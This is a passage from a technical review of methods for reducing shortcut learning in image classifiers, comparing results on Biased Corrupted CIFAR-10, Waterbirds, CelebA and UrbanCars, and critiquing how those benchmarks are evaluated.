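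| Images blended, at 99% alignment | Unbiased test (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0 |
| Any two images | 37.2 |
| Two suspected aligned images | 32.9 |
| Two suspected exceptions | 48.4 |
| One of each | 50.9 |

Ordinary Mixup lowered accuracy: it blends any two images, and nearly always picks two aligned ones. Blending helps only when the blends include the exceptions. The learned distribution, from which the paper takes its title, adds at most one point to accuracy, and nothing at 99% alignment.

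The same paper tested how much a better list of the exceptions would help. At 99% alignment, accuracy was 54.7% with a true list, 50.6% with the method's own guesses and 29.7% with a random list. Finding the exceptions therefore matters, but the method's guesses already provide most of the gain that a perfect list would, and the larger problem is how few exceptions there are.

### Training with no exceptions at all

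*Latent Adversarial Debiasing* set the alignment ratio to 100%, so that every training frog has the same corruption. There are then no exceptions to find or blend. The method instead rewrites every training image so that the shortcut no longer gives the class away:

1. An autoencoder learns to compress each image into a grid of codes, chosen from a fixed list, and to rebuild the image from them.
2. A small classifier with a single hidden layer learns to predict the class from the codes. Because it is so limited, it should rely on whatever is easiest to learn, which is the corruption.
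3. The program changes the codes in four small steps, each time in the direction that makes the small classifier less certain, and moves the result back to the nearest codes on the list.
4. The autoencoder turns the altered codes back into an image, and a ResNet-20 trains on these images with their original labels.

The third step looks for a change $\delta$ to the codes $h$ that maximises the entropy $H$ of the small classifier $f$:

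$$\max_{\delta} H\big(f(\mathrm{quantise}(h + \delta))\big)$$

This reverses TENT, the test-time method, which adjusts a network to lower the entropy. Here the program adjusts the image to raise it.

On weather and digital corruptions, the ResNet-20 trained on the fully aligned set scored 39.93% on images whose corruption was independent of the class. Ordinary training on the same set scored 12.16%, barely above chance. Learning from Failure reached only 31.66%, even though its training set was 99.5% aligned and so included 250 exceptions.

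When the corruption matches the class in every training image, the labels can't show which feature is the shortcut. The method relies on the assumption that it is the easier feature. That is correct here, but if the task were to name the corruption, the same method would erase the feature the network was supposed to learn. The size and number of the steps also matter, because too much change destroys the object and too little leaves the corruption. They were chosen by a brief search with cross-validation, but the paper doesn't specify whether the corruption was linked to the class in the images used for that search.

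The method worked far better on coloured digits, where it reached about 99% under full alignment. A digit's colour can change without affecting its shape, but a blurred photograph is harder to repair, and the autoencoder's reconstructions were also blurry.

Methods that rely on training images that conflict with the shortcut fail when there are none. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) trained several such methods on fully aligned Colored MNIST, where every digit's colour matches its class. Learning from Failure classified 1.1% of conflicting images correctly and feature swapping 0.8%, compared with 91.3% for their own method. It uses a vision-language model to list keywords for every training image, picks the keyword most informative about each class, and has an image-editing model change that attribute, for instance by recolouring a digit. The method needs no labels for the shortcut,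 but a keyword must be able to describe the shortcut and the image-editing model must be able to undo it. Colour meets both requirements, but it would be much harder to tell ten corruptions apart in a photograph 32 pixels wide and then sharpen a blurred frog convincingly.

### Pruning a biased network

BISE, the method introduced in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, starts from a network that has already learned the shortcut. It keeps all the weights fixed and looks for filters to remove, on the theory that a biased network may contain a less biased one. Each filter $i$ gets a number $m_i$, which starts at zero. Training adjusts only these numbers, and the filter stays if $m_i$ ends up at zero or above. The loss is

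$$J = \mathcal{L}_r(\hat{y}, y) + \gamma\,\mathcal{I}(\hat{b}, b)$$

The first term is a weighted classification loss. At 99% alignment, an aligned image has a weight of about 0.1 and a conflicting image has a weight of 90, so conflicting images carry 90% of the total weight, the same as their share of the unbiased test set. The second term measures how well an additional classifier can predict the corruption $b$ from the network's features, and $\gamma$ sets the importance of this term. Both terms require corruption labels.

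The network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. These are its accuracies before pruning, after pruning, and after further training of the remaining weights with the same weighted loss:

| Alignment ratio | Before pruning (%) | After pruning (%) | After finetuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.18 | 55.38 | 57.22 |
| 98% | 33.42 | 42.80 | 50.53 |
| 99% | 26.89 | 23.14 | 42.44 |
| 99.5% | 22.03 | 21.94 | 34.18 |

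At 98% alignment, pruning removed about 90% of the network's parameters, left the rest unchanged, and raised accuracy by nine points. The ordinary network evidently had features that respond to the object, but other features outweighed them. Mummadi and colleagues found much the same in networks that relied mostly on texture. At 99% alignment and above, though, pruning alone gave no improvement, and at 99% the results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 11 points. Either the network no longer had the useful features, or 500 exceptions were too few to find them.

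Finetuning produced most of the gain when the shortcut was strong. The results don't include a network finetuned with the same weights but without pruning, so it is hard to tell how much pruning contributed to the final accuracy. Pruning did cut the number of calculations per image by 39% to 58%.

The next table compares BISE with the earlier methods. The scores for feature swapping are for the weather and digital corruptions and come from the appendix of that method's paper.

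| Method | Information about the corruption | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Label for every image | 53.15 | 40.19 | 32.11 | 29.26 |
| Learning from Failure | None | 59.95 | 49.43 | 41.37 | 31.66 |
| Feature swapping | None | 60.18 | 52.01 | 44.43 | 36.89 |
| Learnable mixing | None | 64.7 | 57.4 | 50.8 | 43.9 |
| BISE with finetuning | Label for every image | 57.22 | 50.53 | 42.44 | 34.18 |

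*Bias In, Bias Out?* reports the highest accuracy in its own comparison at every alignment ratio, but it leaves out learnable mixing, which scored higher two years earlier without corruption labels, also starting from a pretrained ResNet-18. The papers don't all use the same corruptions, and the choice of corruptions can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. Learning from Failure scored 33.07% on the random selection in the feature-swapping paper and 41.54% when the same researchers ran it on the weather and digital list. The table is therefore better evidence of the approximate accuracy these methods reach than of how they rank. By 2026, methods at 99% alignment reach roughly 40% to 50%, while a small network trained without the shortcut reached 80% in 2020.

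### Memorised exceptions and validation sets

Most of these methods use a biased helper network to identify the exceptions, but the helper can memorise them within a few passes over the data. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the helper only on generated images, so that it never sees a real exception during training. The images come from a generator trained on the biased training set, class by class. When at least 95% of the frogs are blurred, the generator should produce almost only blurred frogs. The trained helper then classifies the real images, and an image counts as an exception if the helper gets it wrong and its loss is well above average. These exception labels can replace the true group labels in Group DRO, or the helper's losses can be used in a scheme like Learning from Failure.

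An older remedy is to stop training the helper early, but it is hard to know when to stop. Ciranni and colleagues point out that one widely used method of this kind needs validation images with shortcut labels to choose the stopping point. A method that uses no corruption labels in training can therefore still depend on them for validation.

The choice of the final network raises the same issue. Accuracy rises and falls during training, and researchers have to pick one version to report. Seo and colleagues made this choice in two ways for networks trained on a fully aligned version of Waterbirds. These are the results for Learning from Failure:

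| How they chose the version | Conflicting images (%) | Aligned images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on validation images like the training set | 39.91 | 83.47 |
| Accuracy on conflicting test images | 71.58 | 63.64 |

The training was identical, so the 32-point difference on conflicting images comes entirely from the selection. Seo and colleagues report that several earlier papers, including the one on feature swapping, selected by accuracy on conflicting test images. They didn't repeat the experiment on Corrupted CIFAR-10, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but it may have raised scores in the "None" rows above. It didn't affect the BISE scores, which come from the last step of pruning, with no selection on a validation set.

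Biased helpers remain in use in 2026. Fazla and Hashemi use one to choose which training images to keep, then train an ordinary network on the selection. Their method improved accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 11.33% with a tenth of the Waterbirds training set. Large pretrained models may need different methods. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compared debiasing methods on UrbanCars, another dataset for studying shortcuts, using fixed features from CLIP. Most of the methods had lower accuracy on the worst group than a linear classifier with no debiasing.

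## 2022 to 2026: doubts about the evaluation

At 99.5% alignment, networks given ordinary training scored 17.93% on the unbiased test set in Nam and colleagues' 2020 paper and 22.03% in *Bias In, Bias Out?* in 2026. Neither network was protected against the shortcut, so the four-point gap reflects differences in the data, networks and training. The gap is larger than some debiasing methods' lead over their rivals.

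### Different datasets under one name

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, built another version as part of a wider critique of debiasing benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training on five versions:

| Version | Corruptions and network | 98% aligned (%) | 99.5% aligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | weather and digital; ResNet-20 | 30.21 | 17.93 |
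| Nam and colleagues | noise and blur; ResNet-20 | 28.29 | 17.37 |
| *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* | six from the first list and four from the second; ResNet-18 | 30.06 | 23.08 |
| Kuang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 35.43 | |
| *Bias In, Bias Out?* | ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet | 33.42 | 22.03 |

The third version has only about 45,000 training images, so at 99% alignment a method has 442 exceptions to learn from instead of 500. Zhu and colleagues run a different kind of experiment, in which they train a ResNet-50 without labels and then fit a linear classifier to its features.

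No fixed correction would make these scores comparable. The pretrained ResNet-18 scored about one percentage point lower than the randomly initialized one in the third row at 99.5% alignment, but almost eight points higher at 95% (47.18% against 39.42%).

The gain from a debiasing method varies even more. These are three results for Learning from Failure at 98% alignment:

| Experiment | Ordinary training (%) | Learning from Failure (%) | Gain (points) |
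|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues, weather and digital | 30.21 | 49.43 | 19.2 |
| *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* | 30.06 | 39.91 | 9.9 |
| Kuang and colleagues | 35.43 | 39.04 | 3.6 |

The choice of corruptions probably explains most of the gap between the first two rows, because the paper in the second row reports 50.45% and 49.05% on Nam and colleagues' two lists.

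Copying scores from one paper to another hides such differences. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, the scores for four rival methods are identical to those in the 2021 paper, whose networks had no pretraining. At 95% alignment, BISE, the pruning method, reached 57.22% after finetuning, against 51.13% for feature swapping. But relative to each paper's own baseline, BISE gained 10.0 points and feature swapping gained 11.7. At 99% alignment, BISE leads even by this measure, with a gain of 15.6 points against 10.7.

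One argument for copying baseline results from the original papers is that a method's inventors have more reason than their competitors to tune it well. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026), which uses other datasets, copies its baselines and gives fairness as the reason. But the comparison is fair only if the datasets, networks and pretraining match.

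The most reliable comparisons are between methods that one group ran on the same images, with the same starting network and the same rule for choosing the final version. Across papers, only broad patterns are reliable, such as the drop in accuracy to roughly 20% for ordinary training at 99.5% alignment. Rankings may not carry over to other datasets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark performed poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem.

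### Choosing which network to report

Seo and colleagues' experiment on Waterbirds showed how much a score can depend on which version of a trained network researchers report. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that the papers on Learning from Failure, feature swapping and ReBias didn't specify how that version was chosen. Researchers usually hold back some training images as a validation set and pick the version with the highest accuracy on them. On a biased dataset, this favours versions that rely on the shortcut, because nearly all the validation images are aligned.

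Rounded results from Nam and colleagues at 99% alignment show how badly this can go. The last column is a score that Lee and colleagues propose as a replacement:

| Network | Aligned images (%) | Conflicting images (%) | Biased validation set (%) | Unbiased test set (%) | AC score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99 | 14 | 98.2 | 22.5 | 24.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 58 | 40 | 57.8 | 41.8 | 47.3 |

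Validation accuracy favours the first network by 40 points, although it does far worse on the unbiased test set. The Align-Conflict score, or AC score, is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on aligned and conflicting validation images:

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{2\,A_{\text{aligned}}\,A_{\text{conflicting}}}{A_{\text{aligned}} + A_{\text{conflicting}}}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if either accuracy is low, so a network can't get a good score by following the shortcut. The number of images of each kind doesn't affect the score.

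Lee and colleagues trained networks in nine ways, including ordinary training, and compared the two selection rules. On Colored MNIST, when 1% of the images were exceptions, choosing by AC score instead of validation accuracy raised average accuracy on the unbiased test set from 45.6% to 55.6%. On Waterbirds, average accuracy on conflicting images rose from 36.1% to 54.8%. The gain was only 1.5 points on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which age correlates with gender, and it was close to zero on Colored MNIST when 20% of the images were exceptions. They didn't test Corrupted CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how much the rule matters there.

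The protocol also uses the same network for every method on a given dataset, averages five runs and adds a milder setting with 20% exceptions. It doesn't require a bias-free validation set, which would take scarce exceptions away from training, but someone still has to label each validation image as aligned or conflicting with the bias.

Other experiments suggest that access to such labels can matter a great deal. *Just Train Twice* (2021) introduces a method of the same name, which trains a second network with extra weight on the images that a first one got wrong. The paper reports that the method's accuracy on the worst group "plummets" on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, when researchers tune for average validation accuracy. The same happened to Learning from Failure. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, choosing the pruned network with a validation set gave 80.4% worst-group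 accuracy on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, while taking the last version gave 67.9%. On coloured digits at 99% alignment, the same choice made a difference of only 0.4 points.

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) calls this loss in accuracy the "Price of Unawareness". A value above 1 means that choosing a network without group labels gave lower worst-group accuracy than the same method could have achieved with them.

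*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) avoids the labels by using a deliberately biased network. It sorts the validation images by their true class $y$ and the biased network's answer $b$, then averages the accuracy over all the groups:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,b} \mathrm{acc}(y,b)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. A foggy frog that the biased network calls a bird falls in a small group that counts as much as the large group of blurred frogs.

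Both rules would have too few images to work with on biased Corrupted CIFAR-10. A validation set of 5,000 photographs at 99% alignment has about 50 exceptions. An accuracy of 40% on 50 images has a standard error of seven points, so selecting by AC score could easily pick the wrong version, although testing every version on the same images reduces the problem. If the biased network followed the corruption perfectly, the label-free rule would spread those 50 exceptions over 90 groups, and more than half of the groups would probably be empty.

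### How strong and how common real shortcuts are

Kuang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the benchmarks exaggerate the problem. Using two measurements, they argue that shortcuts in real data are usually weaker and affect fewer images than in the benchmarks.

The first is *bias magnitude*, which measures how much a feature $a$, such as blur, changes the probabilities of the classes:

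$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid a)\big) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}$$

In biased Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 99% alignment, each class makes up 10% of all the photographs. Among the blurred ones, 99% are frogs and each of the other classes makes up about 0.11%. The magnitude of blur is therefore

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.99} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.1}{0.00111} \approx -0.23 + 4.05 = 3.82$$

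in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

The order in which Kuang and colleagues write the two distributions makes severe benchmarks look more extreme. In their order, the value has no upper limit and becomes infinite at 100% alignment. In the reverse order, it can never exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, and is 2.22 at 99% alignment. At 50% alignment, their order gives 0.37 nats, about a tenth of its value at 99%, while the reverse order gives 0.51, almost a quarter of its value at 99%.

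The second quantity, *bias prevalence*, is the share of images that have any feature whose magnitude exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{Prv} = \sum_{a\,:\,\rho_a > \theta} P(a)$$

With a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 1 in the existing benchmarks, because every image carries a predictive feature. It is 0.08 in COCO, a collection of web photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men. It is 0.15 in COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants whose race is correlated with a commercial program's estimate of their risk of reoffending. An image without a predictive feature is *bias-neutral*, a category that the division into aligned and conflicting images leaves out.

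A simple example shows why a high prevalence requires special conditions. Suppose that half of the photographs in a collection show frogs and half show trucks, and that 10% are blurred, all of them photographs of frogs. Blur then identifies the class with certainty, but sharpness is a weak clue, since 44% of the sharp photographs still show frogs. Only a tenth of the images therefore carry a useful clue. For both blur and sharpness to be strong clues, about half of the photographs would have to be blurred, to match the share of frogs. Kuang and colleagues prove a general version of this for two classes and a feature with two values. Biased Corrupted CIFAR-10 meets the condition by design, because its ten classes are equally common and so are its ten corruptions.

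The evidence from real data supports the argument only weakly, because COMPAS contains no images and each prevalence figure describes one pair of attributes in one dataset. The paper's appendix also describes a counterexample in CelebA, where heavy makeup and gender are related in the same way as the class and the shortcut in the benchmarks, with most images in the matching groups. Strong, common shortcuts therefore occur in real photographs, though they may not be typical.

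### Debiasing when there is little to remove

The practical question is whether methods designed for severe bias still work when the bias is mild. Kuang and colleagues tested this by changing how corruptions and classes go together in Corrupted CIFAR-10. They used four training sets:

- unbiased: no corruption predicts a class
- weak: every corruption goes with its own class 50% of the time
- strong but rare: one corruption goes with its class 98% of the time, and the others predict nothing
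- strong and common: all ten corruptions go with their classes 98% of the time, as in the usual benchmark

They describe the weak setting as low in prevalence too. But all ten corruptions have a magnitude of 0.37 nats, which is above the 0.1 threshold, so by their own formula its prevalence is 1. These are the average accuracies on a balanced test set:

| Training set | Ordinary training (%) | Learning from Failure (%) | With shuffling (%) | Feature swapping (%) | With shuffling (%) |
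|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 67.91 | 52.04 | 57.29 | 58.50 | 64.58 |
| Weak | 64.29 | 55.44 | 62.78 | 56.06 | 61.98 |
| Strong but rare | 65.05 | 54.15 | 63.06 | 54.53 | 61.61 |
| Strong and common | 35.43 | 39.04 | 41.55 | 39.51 | 42.80 |

(The shuffling columns show a remedy described below.)

Both debiasing methods helped only in the last row. On unbiased data, Learning from Failure scored 16 points lower than ordinary training. This matters because people who use these methods often don't know whether their data contains a shortcut. With weak bias, Learning from Failure scored lower even on conflicting images, the ones it is supposed to help, at 55.0% against 62.5% for ordinary training.

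Lee and colleagues had seen the same pattern on other datasets. With 20% exceptions, ordinary training scored 95.5% on the unbiased test set of BFFHQ, compared with 83.6% for Learning from Failure and 91.0% for feature swapping. Such data still had bias to remove, since on Waterbirds with 20% exceptions an ordinary network was almost 20 points more accurate on aligned images than on conflicting ones.

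Kuang and colleagues trace the failure to the biased helper network, whose mistakes determine which images the main network concentrates on. When nearly every image fits a shortcut, the helper can learn the shortcut and little else. When most images are neutral, it has to learn to recognize the objects to do well, so it gets neutral images right too. Suppose the helper gives a neutral photograph of a truck a 90% probability of being a truck, and the main network gives it 60%. Their losses are 0.11 and 0.51, so the photograph gets a weight of $0.11/(0.11+0.51)$, or about 0.17. If the helper had learned nothing about trucks and given the correct class 10%, the weight would be 0.82.

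The main network's training therefore gives little weight to photographs from which it could learn about trucks without a shortcut. Measurements on Colored MNIST with one predictive colour confirmed that neutral images had low weights. This can't be the whole explanation for the weak setting, where no image is neutral. There, a network that uses only the corruption can classify about half the images correctly, so training again pushes the helper to learn the objects, and its mistakes become less reliable for identifying the exceptions.

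### Shuffling the helper's images

The proposed remedy, Debias in Destruction, keeps the helper network from learning to recognize objects. It cuts each of the helper's training images into square patches and shuffles the patches, while the main network trains on intact images. Shuffling a blurred photograph of a frog breaks up the frog's outline but leaves the blur inside each patch, so the helper can still learn the shortcut.

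Shuffling improved both methods on all four training sets, by between 2.5 and 8.9 points. In the first three rows of the table, though, both still did worse than ordinary training, so debiasing remained harmful on mildly biased data. Shuffling worked much better on unbiased coloured digits, where it raised Learning from Failure from 70.2% to 93.2%, against 94.1% for ordinary training. This may be because shuffling removes a digit's shape, its only identifying feature, but can leave clues in a photograph, such as a patch of green skin that suggests a frog.

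The gain also depended heavily on the size of the patches. In the strong but rare setting, Learning from Failure scored 54.2% without shuffling and 63.1% with patches 8 pixels wide. With patches 2, 4 or 16 pixels wide, it scored between 53.7% and 55.4%. Kuang and colleagues give the image size as 32 pixels in one place and 224 in another, so it isn't clear how much of an image each patch covered.

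Shuffling requires knowing what the network is supposed to learn, though not what the shortcut is. For CelebA, where the task is to name hair colour, the helper's images were stripped of colour instead of shuffled.

The results on real data are less discouraging than those in the table above. On CelebA, the Just Train Twice method raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1%, though average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 80.5%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 50.9% to 59.5% on CivilComments but fell from 76.4% to 73.0% on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Existing methods can therefore help with real shortcuts, sometimes with a large drop in average accuracy, but it is hard to tell in advance which datasets they will help with.

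### In defence of an artificial benchmark

Changing how the benchmark is used would answer some of these objections better than abandoning it. Kuang and colleagues made their weaker shortcuts from Corrupted CIFAR-10 by changing a few probabilities. Researchers can't as easily adjust the link between skateboards and men in COCO without changing anything else. A paper could report results at 10%, 50% and 98% alignment to show whether a method does harm when there is little or no bias.

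The benchmark's other main advantage is that researchers know exactly which shortcut was added. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in natural data, the attributes people label may differ from the shortcuts a model uses. But a model could also use regularities already present in CIFAR-10, such as the blue behind most ships and airplanes, and balancing the corruptions in the test set doesn't remove these.

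The small images also reduce the computation that experiments need. *Bias In, Bias Out?* reports that a ResNet-18 needs 37 million calculations for one of these photographs and 1,819 million for one from CelebA, about 49 times as many. This makes it practical to repeat a comparison over several alignment ratios, selections of corruptions and random starts, which is necessary because the versions of the dataset differ.

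The severe setting is of more limited value as a stress test, because a debiasing method that copes with 98% alignment may do damage at 50%. It can test whether a method extracts anything useful from a few hundred exceptions, which is a real problem when exceptions are rare. A method that fails this test may still be suitable for milder bias.

### Two shortcuts at once

Biased Corrupted CIFAR-10 adds only one shortcut to each image. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, from October 2026, reports results on UrbanCars, which has two: both the background and a second object beside the vehicle predict the type of vehicle. A linear classifier trained on fixed CLIP features, with no debiasing, scored 38.7% on the worst group. The four earlier debiasing methods that alter those features scored between 3.2% and 11.3%.

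Some methods struggled partly because they rely on a language model to identify the shortcuts, and it did so poorly. But even when given the correct shortcuts, two of these methods reached only 17.7% and 21.0%, probably because the two shortcuts overlap in CLIP's features. Removing one also removes part of the other, and the classifier then relies on what remains.

The result depends on the type of classifier. When the classifier compared image features directly with CLIP's features for written class descriptions, undebiased CLIP scored 0% on the worst group, and two earlier methods scored 58.1% and 61.3%. So "worse than no debiasing" applies to the trained linear classifier, which had a much higher baseline without debiasing.

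These experiments don't directly test the methods used on Corrupted CIFAR-10, most of which train the whole network instead of correcting fixed features. They aren't evidence against artificial benchmarks either, since UrbanCars is itself made of composite images. But a similar failure does occur in small networks. *Bias In, Bias Out?* includes results for digits with one colour on the left of the background and another on the right, which match the digit in 99% and 95% of the training images:

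| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | Learning from Failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the left colour conflicts | 30.3 | 98.6 |
| Only the right colour conflicts | 97.2 | 4.7 |
| Both colours conflict | 5.2 | 5.1 |

The ordinary network relied mainly on the left colour. Learning from Failure almost completely removed that reliance but made the network rely on the right colour instead. If the background had contained only one colour, the method would have appeared to succeed.
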